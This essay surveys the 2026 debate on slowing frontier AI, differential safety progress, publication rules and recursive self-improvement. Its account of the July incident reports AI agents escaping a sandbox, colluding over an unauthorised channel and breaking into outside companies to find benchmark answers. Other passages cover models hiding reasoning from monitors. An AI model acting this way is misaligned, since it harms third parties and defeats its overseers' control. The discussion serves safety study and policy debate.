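# Separating AI safety progress from capability growth, and how laboratories could commit to slowing down

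## Safety research, capability research and the pace of frontier AI

Frontier labs are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Labs often say they must build the most capable systems to learn how to make them safe. Critics answer that safety research can be done and published without speeding up the development of the next model.

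The dispute gained practical importance in 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They called this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities rise without stopping development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set off the day's exchanges with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He ruled out a halt and asked companies to take enough time to align their models (to train them to behave as people intend) and to safeguard them. A pause goes further than pacing because it halts some part of training, internal use or release, either for a stated time or until a stated condition is met.

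### From pretraining to release

A frontier model goes through several stages, and a company can slow any one of them while leaving the rest alone.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of data. A lab runs tens of thousands of specialised chips for months to do this, according to a 2024 interview with Amodei summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Labs track the result with perplexity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes it as a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, on average, in data kept out of its training. The logarithmic form is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model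 that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0.

On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model scored about 0.76 and began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, they are equivalent to an even choice among roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 tokens. These small numerical differences accompany large differences in what the models can do, and Pachocki concludes that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining.

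The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from people who judge the answers or from problems with a clearly right or wrong result. Pachocki doubts that this is a separate stage. In 2025 remarks published in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*, he pointed out that a model learns to reason on top of what it gained in pretraining.

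Internal tests and outside audits follow. Then, often well before any customer sees the model, the lab's own staff use it to write code and help build its successor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, learned of three such unreleased models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Finally, the lab releases the model to everyone or to selected customers.

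"Slowing down" can therefore mean giving up very different things. A lab that puts off pretraining delays its next generation of models while it goes on selling the current one. Anthropic did this in November 2026, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted that its smaller-scale research continued. A lab that stops reinforcement learning stops improving its existing models. A limit on internal use restricts how much one model can speed up the development of the next. Anthropic, for example, is experimenting with a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with capability research, which Lotz (2026) described in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A hold on release costs the lab sales and keeps the model away from people who might misuse it, but the company can still use the model internally, so the frontier need not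 slow at all. Anthropic also has a hold of this kind in place, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* treats as distinct from the delay to pretraining.

Limiting one stage of AI development also does little to limit the others. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to models that reason step by step, so a cap on pretraining would not have covered most of it.

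### Capability research and safety research

Capability research is work that mainly makes AI systems able to do more. One clear example is algorithmic research on pretraining, in which researchers look for changes to the training method that lower perplexity with the same chips and data. Another is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which labs used to turn GPT-4's rough ability to think aloud into today's reasoning models.

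Safety research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm at a given level of capability. One example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a separate system reads the reasoning steps that a model writes out and flags signs of unwanted behaviour. Another is alignment auditing, in which researchers probe a finished model for tendencies its developers did not intend, such as behaving better when it can tell it is being tested.

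Some work is both safety and capability research. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. Raters can reward a refusal to help with a weapon, and they can also reward a clear paragraph. The same process turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that people can use. If a researcher set out only to make the model better behaved, the extra usefulness would be a capability externality, a gain in general capability that safety research causes as a side effect. The size of that gain depends partly on what one counts as capability. Pachocki's essay treats everything after pretraining as a way of drawing out abilities the model already had. Human feedback adds little on that view, but it adds a great deal if one counts what customers can get done with the model.

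Labs do sort their staff along this line. By late November Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Safety work is exempt from the 14-day wait, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches, objected that Anthropic alone decides which projects qualify. The objection has some force, because the same work can improve both safety and capability. Mathur also reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a number that Amodei presents as typical of what AI-driven searches now find across the industry. A model that gets better at finding such flaws helps to protect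 its maker but could also be used to break into other people's computers.

Most people in this debate, whatever they think of the labs, want differential progress, meaning protective work that advances faster than the dangerous capability it must keep up with. A lab can pursue this by putting more into safety research, less into capability research, or both, as Anthropic says it is doing now.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

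One claim is that safety research can progress without faster progress in capabilities. Evidence for or against it would include whether useful safety results came from models that were already old, and whether safety methods also made products more capable. The claim concerns the rate of capability progress more than the level, since a safety researcher may well need access to a strong model without needing a stronger one to arrive sooner. In his September essay, Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, but he calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right on both counts, safety research needed models to reach a certain level of capability, and it could now benefit from a year or two of slower capability growth.

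The other claim is that labs should say in advance when they will slow down. Each lab would name a trigger, an observable event or measurement that commits it to slowing down, before anyone knows whether the trigger will be convenient. In his November essay, Pachocki sketches how this might work across the industry. There would be a first limit on development, defined by a measurement that labs can compare, and a concrete achievement that would allow them to go past it, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Anthropic's delay to pretraining was different. Amodei described it as proactive and said that no incident had prompted it. That may be to the company's credit, but outsiders could not have predicted the delay from any published rule and cannot infer from it what Anthropic will do next time.

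A person can hold either claim without the other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a leading company pulls the rest towards safer practice even though its lead also accelerates the field, yet he wants limits on pace written into law. Someone else might be sure that safety research would do well without faster models and still oppose binding limits on labs because, as the former Trump official David Sacks and others argued in September, a country that slows down lets its adversaries catch up.

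### Recursive self-improvement

The claim about advance promises would matter less if AI progressed at a steady rate, because a lab could see the danger coming and respond. The main reason to doubt that a lab will have time is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. People call it "full" when no human takes part. Researchers or models find ideas that make the next model better, and that model is then better at finding ideas. Each cycle may take less time than the one before.

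Safety research could speed up in the same way, since models can help with that too. Pachocki expects them to, but he thinks the help is unlikely to come fast enough to keep up with what they might do for pretraining. He argues by analogy with mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and solutions began to arrive one after another once it upgraded to a model at the 0.76 level. He thinks a similar rush of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. The analogy gives his view some support but is far from conclusive. Deep learning, as he concedes, relies more on experiment than mathematics does, and even a clever idea takes chips and time to test. He replies that the field has often missed simple insights for years.

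Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, stated that "we are not there yet" and that full self-improvement is not inevitable, but the company has reported considerable movement toward it. It says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In June it also disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, a figure repeated in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September, Anthropic estimated in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Its estimate in the October card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees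 who used the company's best internal model that month rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

OpenAI has been more cautious about crediting automation. Pachocki's essay shows a steep acceleration in 2026. He attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The company says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the primary driver of the faster pace. AI may be contributing more at one lab than at the other, or the labs may be measuring its contribution differently.

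All of these figures are self-reported, and some are weak even by that standard. Lines of code measure volume, so an eightfold increase does not mean that a lab has eight times as many ideas. The 12-fold estimate came from informal polls on Slack, the workplace chat service. METR judged it very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. For part of this period, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons to look formidable. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the June warning was sincere; he thought that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Still, in its own review in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's rate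 of progress had nearly doubled, with a wide margin of error. Progress does seem to have sped up, as the labs' figures indicate, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

### July to December 2026

An incident during an OpenAI test in July did the most to turn these worries into public positions. OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents exploit software flaws, and had reduced the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes OpenAI's account, according to which the agents used a previously unknown flaw in a piece of network software to escape their closed environment, gained the privileges to reach a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models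 and datasets, might hold the benchmark's solutions. They broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports METR's later finding that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but argued that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have done catastrophic harm. One of the models involved had not been released, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

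The main public turns on pace from that point were these:

- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which led it to pause some of its own training, as Axios reported.
- Late July: More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that, as The Decoder stressed, asked Washington to help develop the means to slow down and did not call for a pause.
- 19 August: Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described a lull at the frontier while the White House planned to vet new models before wide release.
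- 6 September: Pachocki urged "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns in an essay titled "An Alien Mind", according to Exame.
- 12 September: Amodei called for pacing, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis backed him the same day.
- September: OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as it recalled in *People must remain in control of the future*.
- Late September: OpenAI dropped the planned release of a successor to GPT-6 Astra after poorer safety results, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Exame cites.
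- 29 September: Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed a White House accord under which they police themselves.
- 26 October: Anthropic filed its share prospectus, which already mentioned a delay to pretraining of more than a month, as Tech Trenches pointed out.
- 5 November: METR published its review of the pace of research at Anthropic, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) set against Amodei's appeals to slow down.
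- 19 November: Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq.
- 22 November: Pachocki proposed common limits on development, and Altman supported him, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).
- 30 November: Amodei announced the delay to pretraining and the 14-day wait; hours later Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz reported.
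- Early December: Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and noted the company's decision to admit some form of embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a lab.

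## The case for advancing safety without advancing capabilities

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* quotes Amodei's call in September to pace capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". If risk prevention has to keep up with dangerous capabilities, a lab should consider how much each of its research projects speeds up either one, as well as when to release its models.

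### The argument from time

The argument is that making AI systems safe takes time, and safety methods need to be ready before dangerous capabilities arrive. Some research speeds up both safety and capabilities, so a lab that pursues it may leave the gap between them unchanged or widen it.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, centers his 2026 essay about capability restraint on the need for enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity. He hopes AI systems will do much of the alignment research, since human researchers are few and slow, but the time available to those systems would still matter. The steps of safety work also depend on one another. Researchers train a model, look for faults, try a fix, and then check whether the fix removed the fault or only taught the model to hide it.

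Safety measures that come late may be worth very little. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of permissive action links, the coded locks that began to guard nuclear weapons against misuse in the 1960s. The military resented them, put off using them properly for years, and may have set the codes to all zeros. With AI there might be no time to catch up. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use a rough equation in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, in which case the risk would have no upper limit and a safety method that arrived a month later would be useless.

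A research result that advances safety can still leave it further behind if the result also advances capabilities. As an invented example, suppose that safety needs 36 more months of work and that critical capability, the level at which a failure could be catastrophic, is 30 months away, so safety will be 6 months late. A research team then publishes a result that saves 4 months of safety work, leaving 32. If the result also brings critical capability 1 month closer, to 29 months away, the shortfall drops to 3 months. If it brings critical capability 5 months closer, to 25 months away, the shortfall rises to 7 months. In general, when a result saves *a* months of safety work and brings critical capability *b* months closer, the new shortfall is 6 − *a* + *b* months.

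So a team can make real progress on its own problem and still leave everyone worse off. This doesn't mean researchers should avoid every side effect. A result that saved 2 months and brought capability no closer would leave a shortfall of 4 months, which is worse than 3. A lab should look for the largest difference between *a* and *b*. A lab could also reduce the shortfall to 3 months without publishing anything, by delaying critical capability by 3 months.

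Nobody knows *b* in advance. If the team thought 1 month and 5 months were equally likely, the expected shortfall after publication would be 5, slightly better than 6, but publishing would have an even chance of increasing the shortfall. The people who estimate *b* also usually want to publish.

### From nanotechnology to AI

Before the frontier labs existed, Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) advised favouring protective technology, an approach he called differential technological development. He doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial value, at least where it needed no rare materials or large factories. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He argued that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of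 others. In nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build weapons. In biology, he wanted faster research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and slower development of warfare agents.

Bostrom also considered work that advances offence and defence equally (the case in which *a* equals *b*), and called it neutral for security. He made an exception for countries "we identify as responsible", whose neutral work would increase their advantage over potential enemies. People now defend careful AI labs with a similar argument. Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, because he thought people would have to face its dangers at some point and having it early would help with other risks. The idea that critics now use against frontier labs first appeared in this essay, which favoured getting superintelligence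 soon. Sandberg describes a later version of Bostrom's reasoning, which recommends a cautious but speedy approach to AI, and says that the AI safety community still debates it.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators. They modelled it on clean energy, where advancing low-emission technologies reduces the harm from older ones. The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to change when it arrives, and the team found that both are sometimes possible. When announcing the preprint, they said they had also considered the name "differential progress" and saw merit in covering methods and institutions as well as technologies. The broader term suits AI better, since an alignment technique or a rule about who may use a model is hardly a technology in the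 ordinary sense.

Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors, sorts protective technologies by how they work. Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing, as carbon capture does with a power plant. Defensive technologies limit the damage it does without changing it, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. In AI, alignment training would count as a safety technology, while fixing flaws in ordinary software before AI agents can exploit them is defensive. One possible substitute is the "tool AI" that Aguirre proposed in 2025, which would not combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith suspects that people would lose more of AI's benefits this way than Aguirre hopes.

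Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. Quantum computers may eventually break nearly all current codes, so government agencies and companies are racing to develop codes that can withstand them. That work does nothing to bring a quantum computer closer, so *b* is zero. The approach is much harder to apply to AI. Sandberg warns that it is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and difficult to predict, and few technologies are more general than AI. He still calls its application to alignment "very clear". That is a fair description of the aim, but it does little to help a researcher decide whether a particular result does more for safety or for capability.

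He offers a practical reason to start with protective work. Preventing a dangerous technology requires everyone who could build it to hold back, while a safety project needs only one willing funder, even if all the others have mistakenly turned it down.

Carlsmith's essay is about capability restraint, which he distinguishes from safety progress and risk evaluation. He says that safety depends on all three. A lab that is ahead can "burn" its lead by slowing down and using the spare months for safety work, without falling behind. A lab can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind, and it could then continue its safety research, probably with more resources than before. Neither choice stops the labs that carry on, so Carlsmith also looks to collective restraint through national regulation or international agreement. He writes that people who reject restraint, while admitting that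 humanity could survive some realistic scenarios only by restraining AI, hold a position that amounts to "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

Carlsmith acknowledges that delaying superintelligence has a downside. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay would have to lower the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight one gives to people now alive and how much to the survival of civilisation. Carlsmith thinks that this would be easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. Because the benefit depends on how much the risk falls each year, a pause without progress on safety would not be worthwhile, however high the risk was at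 the start. He therefore wants alignment research on real AI systems to continue during any period of restraint, and he disagrees with those who would stop it for fear of breakthroughs in capability.

### What separation would mean in practice

A lab that accepted the argument would publish its safety methods, including monitoring tools, auditing procedures and frank accounts of how its models have misbehaved. Everyone becomes a little safer when a rival adopts a better monitor. The lab would withhold training details that raise capability, such as data mixtures and reinforcement learning recipes, because a rival that adopts those gets closer to critical capability.

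Keeping a capability discovery quiet can delay further progress. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, describes the early history of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, few people knew of the technique outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on a language model. Once it became public, labs trained their models to reason this way, which made them significantly more capable. Conjecture concludes that the delay before the technique became widely known had slowed progress drastically. This is only one case, and a mixed one, because chain-of-thought monitoring also relies on written reasoning.

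Researchers could keep their findings secret and still get credit for them. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a journal that would check a result, announce that it exists without giving details, and record who found it first. Grace notes that the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

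Reviewers at AI labs would sometimes misjudge what they were releasing and approve a safety paper whose most useful paragraph is about training models. Soviet military censors made a similar mistake in the 1960s, as Sandberg recounts. They let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no reason to keep it secret. American engineers translated his book and used it in the US stealth bomber project.

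For common kinds of result, a publication rule might look like this:

| Result | Likely effect on the shortfall | What the lab would do |
|---|---|---|
| A way to detect that a model is hiding unwanted behaviour | Reduces it | Publish in full |
| A training change that lowers perplexity | Increases it | Withhold |
| A safety method that also makes models more useful | Depends on which effect is larger | Publish the safety findings and hold back the recipe until someone has estimated both effects |
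| The discovery that an internal model has a dangerous ability | Reduces it, if others can prepare | Disclose the ability but not how the lab produced it |

Commercial labs already have good reason to withhold research. Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure computing environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It would have a motive to do this even if it had no safety concerns. A better test of a lab's sincerity is whether it publishes safety results that embarrass it or help its competitors.

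Separation would also affect how labs justify training runs. A lab should not call a larger run necessary for safety merely because its safety researchers will study the finished model. Conjecture wants a very high standard of proof for such claims. Stronger models bring money, prestige and press coverage, so people will find plausible safety reasons for building them sooner than they find reasons against. A single group can also act on such a reason without asking anyone else, which makes it easier to start capability projects as well as protective ones. Before each run, a lab could ask whether the planned safety studies would work on a model it already has. If they would, the run needs another justification, which the lab should state.

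Separate budgets for safety and capabilities would make this easier to check. Hendrycks and Mazeika list a safety team's headcount, computing allowance and data budget among the factors that determine how safely an organisation works. If a lab reported those figures every year, outsiders could see whether safety's share grew or shrank as the company expanded. Labs should charge projects that serve both purposes to the capability budget. Otherwise, a lab could report a large increase in safety spending by relabelling the training that makes its assistant pleasant to use as safety work.

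Anthropic's 14-day wait separates safety work from capabilities work on a small scale, because it restricts what staff can do with a new model rather than whether they have access to it. The exemption for safety work applies only once the company has judged the model safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Mathur adds that the company assesses the effects of significant algorithmic advances on safety and monitoring before it builds them into training. As described, neither measure stops a safety team's results from being used to improve the next model's capabilities.

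### Influence without the lead

A lab that followed these rules might fall behind, but it could still keep much of its influence on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who wrote from two American universities, argue that researchers without access to strong AI can still shape the field. A good dataset or benchmark makes a vague goal concrete and draws many other people to work on it. METR trains no frontier models, yet it supplied the figures on how many agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face. Investigations like that one require access to a lab's models or records, but nobody involved needs to have the most capable models.

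According to Mathur, Amodei said in November that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. A lab in third place would therefore be studying models about as strong as the leader's were earlier in the year, which is probably good enough for most work on deception or monitoring. Being behind would be a handicap if some form of misbehaviour appeared only in the newest models. Even Amodei, on Mowshowitz's reading, accepts that a company can run his "race to the top" in safety practices from second place.

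A lab that falls behind can keep its influence over research more easily than its influence over what other labs do. A safety method protects nobody until the labs with the strongest models use it, and a lab that has fallen behind cannot make them use it. Carlsmith claims only that leaving the race to do public safety research would help "somewhat" with the danger from those who stay in it.

### Where the case is weak

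Many results advance both safety and capabilities, and people disagree about how much that matters. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks it matters little. In remarks that Conjecture quotes, he argues that safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, are not trying to speed it up, and work on methods that others would increasingly have developed anyway. If a rival would have made the same discovery 2 months later, *b* can hardly be more than 2. Christiano also sees a danger in holding back, because people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower now but more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Unused capability that builds up in this way is usually called an overhang.

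Conjecture replies that using up an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities sooner, and that a small gain early on an exponential curve can bring catastrophe significantly closer. The second point is weaker than it looks, because on a plain exponential a 10% gain brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, about 1.1 months if capability doubles every 8 months. An early gain does more only if it also makes growth faster, which it can do by attracting investment, for instance. Conjecture notes that the field was under little market pressure before ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback.

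Conjecture makes a simpler, stronger argument that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses one. Ten results that each bring critical capability half a month closer would together bring it five months closer. Whether typical safety results have side effects that large is an empirical question, and neither Christiano nor Conjecture offers a measurement.

The worked example also assumes that researchers can do the 36 months of safety work in any order and on any model. One argument Grace has heard against slowing AI down is that safety work goes best just before the dangerous system exists. Suppose the last 12 months of the work require a model that will be available only from month 24. Safety then cannot be ready before month 36, however quickly researchers finish the rest, so a result that shortens the early work by 4 months would not make it ready any sooner. More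 time between month 24 and the arrival of critical capability would help. Someone who holds this view has reason to worry less about separation now and more about slowing down later, provided the labs actually do slow down then.

If stronger models speed up alignment work by automating research, as Carlsmith hopes, then *a* and *b* are not independent. An advance that brought critical capability 5 months closer might also save 6 months of safety work, which would shrink the shortfall. Pachocki doubts that such help will arrive fast enough, which is a reason not to count on it, but nobody has shown that he is right.

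Secrecy about capabilities can hide risk. A lab that guards its training methods can use that as an excuse to limit inspectors' access. Mowshowitz writes that labs have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. The public can also be slow to learn what the strongest systems can do, as it was in July, when one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Labs can reduce the problem by sharing their training methods only with evaluators bound to confidentiality, while promptly publishing test results and incidents. This would still lose some of the benefit of secrecy, because knowing that a capability is possible helps competitors build it.

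## The case for doing safety research at the frontier

Amodei and a group of colleagues from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 to build AI themselves because they worried about its dangers. Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, left with them because he thought Altman was commercialising the technology too quickly, according to DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI and is not fixed, so a careful company could lower the risk from its rivals' models as well as from its own.

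Scott Alexander recounts in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (Astral Codex Ten) that people with safety concerns also helped found DeepMind and OpenAI. He guesses that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers under safety-conscious leaders, who could take their time checking their work because nobody would be racing them. He thinks OpenAI's creation probably started a race.

Defenders of doing safety research at the frontier argue that safety researchers need the strongest models, that a safety-minded company can influence its competitors, and that revenue funds research and brings political standing. These arguments do not all justify the same thing, because a researcher may only need access to a frontier model, which is much less than owning one, let alone having the best one.

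### Access to the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of the access argument, which holds that safety researchers need to work with frontier models. Anthropic feared that the most serious problems, such as a model that successfully deceives people, might arise only in systems near human level, and it doubted that anyone could make much progress on them with weaker systems. Some safety methods also need a strong model to work. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. In debate, two models argue opposite sides so that a human judge can spot the flaws in a bad argument. Researchers who have only small models cannot test whether either method works.

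Anthropic gave two further reasons. First, researchers need to see how a safety method's performance changes as models grow, because they want it to work on models that do not exist yet. Second, if future models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence of the danger, and Anthropic expected only work on large models to produce it. The company said that if safe AI proved impossible, its job would be to supply that evidence and raise the alarm.

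Interpretability research examines the computations inside a model, and fine-tuning changes the model through further training. Both require control over the model itself, whereas an ordinary customer can only send prompts and read the answers. Anthropic concluded that it had to develop its own systems.

Recent evidence from OpenAI supports the first part of this argument. Pachocki points out in his September essay, *An Alien Mind*, that chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only because of advances in reasoning models. He also reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less in its newest models, the Astra class. Their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI often has to supervise those messages, and supervision gives a model an incentive to hide things. The models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without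 writing any reasoning down. Researchers could not have measured this decline using 2023 models.

The same evidence shows a drawback of gaining such knowledge, since OpenAI learned that its monitor was weakening by building the models that weakened it. Pachocki does not treat this as a reason to continue at full speed, and writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at that pace for much longer.

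OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) went further than Anthropic had. OpenAI called talking about safety and capabilities separately a "false dichotomy" and said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But it also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, which a lab can only aim for if it can tell the two apart, at least roughly.

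Judging by Anthropic's work in 2023, less safety research needs a frontier model than the general argument implies. Its interpretability team had made its progress on small language models. Another project trained traits such as deception into small models to study them safely, and Anthropic said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. In September 2026, Amodei said that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Yet in 2023 Anthropic had considered it necessary to study the frontier models of the time. He could reply that the company had to be at the frontier early to be there now, when models are worth studying. That would be a reason to have kept up with the field, but it would also make the early safety results a weaker justification for doing so.

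The access argument has two newer versions, one about using capable AI systems as research tools and the other about releasing them. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* said that alignment researchers will need capable AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes. Researchers can rent most of these systems, but not the unreleased ones. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the argument for release: theory alone cannot predict every problem, so a lab has to learn from how its systems behave in the real world. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that precautions suited to one model can stop working on the next. When capabilities grow exponentially, a lab that waits for visible harm before it acts will act too late.

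Critics of the labs reply more simply that outside researchers could have access too, as METR did when it investigated the July attack. These researchers would need much more than a customer account, and embedded evaluators do not yet have all the access that the labs promised them. The access argument therefore supports deep access to a frontier model. It supports owning one only to the extent that the owners refuse to share, and does not support being the first to build one.

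Working inside a lab also has problems. In October, three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). This is one side of an employment dispute, but an outside researcher with guaranteed access would not risk being fired by the lab.

People inside the labs tend to draw a broader conclusion from the need for access. In *The Checklist*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman writes that the company's safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology, and he warns of a shortage of chips, a botched pretraining run, or a missed change in how labs build models. This is a fair description from someone whose employer cannot study its rivals' models. But by this reasoning, nearly any capability project can count as support for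 safety, so it doesn't help a lab decide which projects to leave out.

### The race to the top

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found the 2023 essay unpersuasive. In his notes on it, he asked why other labs would take any notice of the safety work that Anthropic published. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using market pressure to get the rest of the industry to follow. He stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. Good practices attract talented people, which encourages rivals to match those practices, and detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the whole industry.

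Amodei's most specific example is recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X.

This gives a rival a selfish reason to behave well. A company that keeps hearing about X has to weigh adopting it against losing more hires, and skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive. The companies don't need an agreement, and no government has to pass a law. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure.

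The account is plausible, but he names neither a practice nor a company that changed its mind. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise X whether or not they care about it, so rivals may misjudge how much it matters. He still thinks the effects are usually good. The pressure also works only for practices that candidates can see and value. It isn't limited to safety either, since a researcher may equally tell a company that it lost out because another lab had better models or more chips.

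The main difficulty, as Amodei acknowledges, is that being ahead gives a company more power to raise other companies' standards through a race to the top, but also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, imperfectly and with many mistakes.

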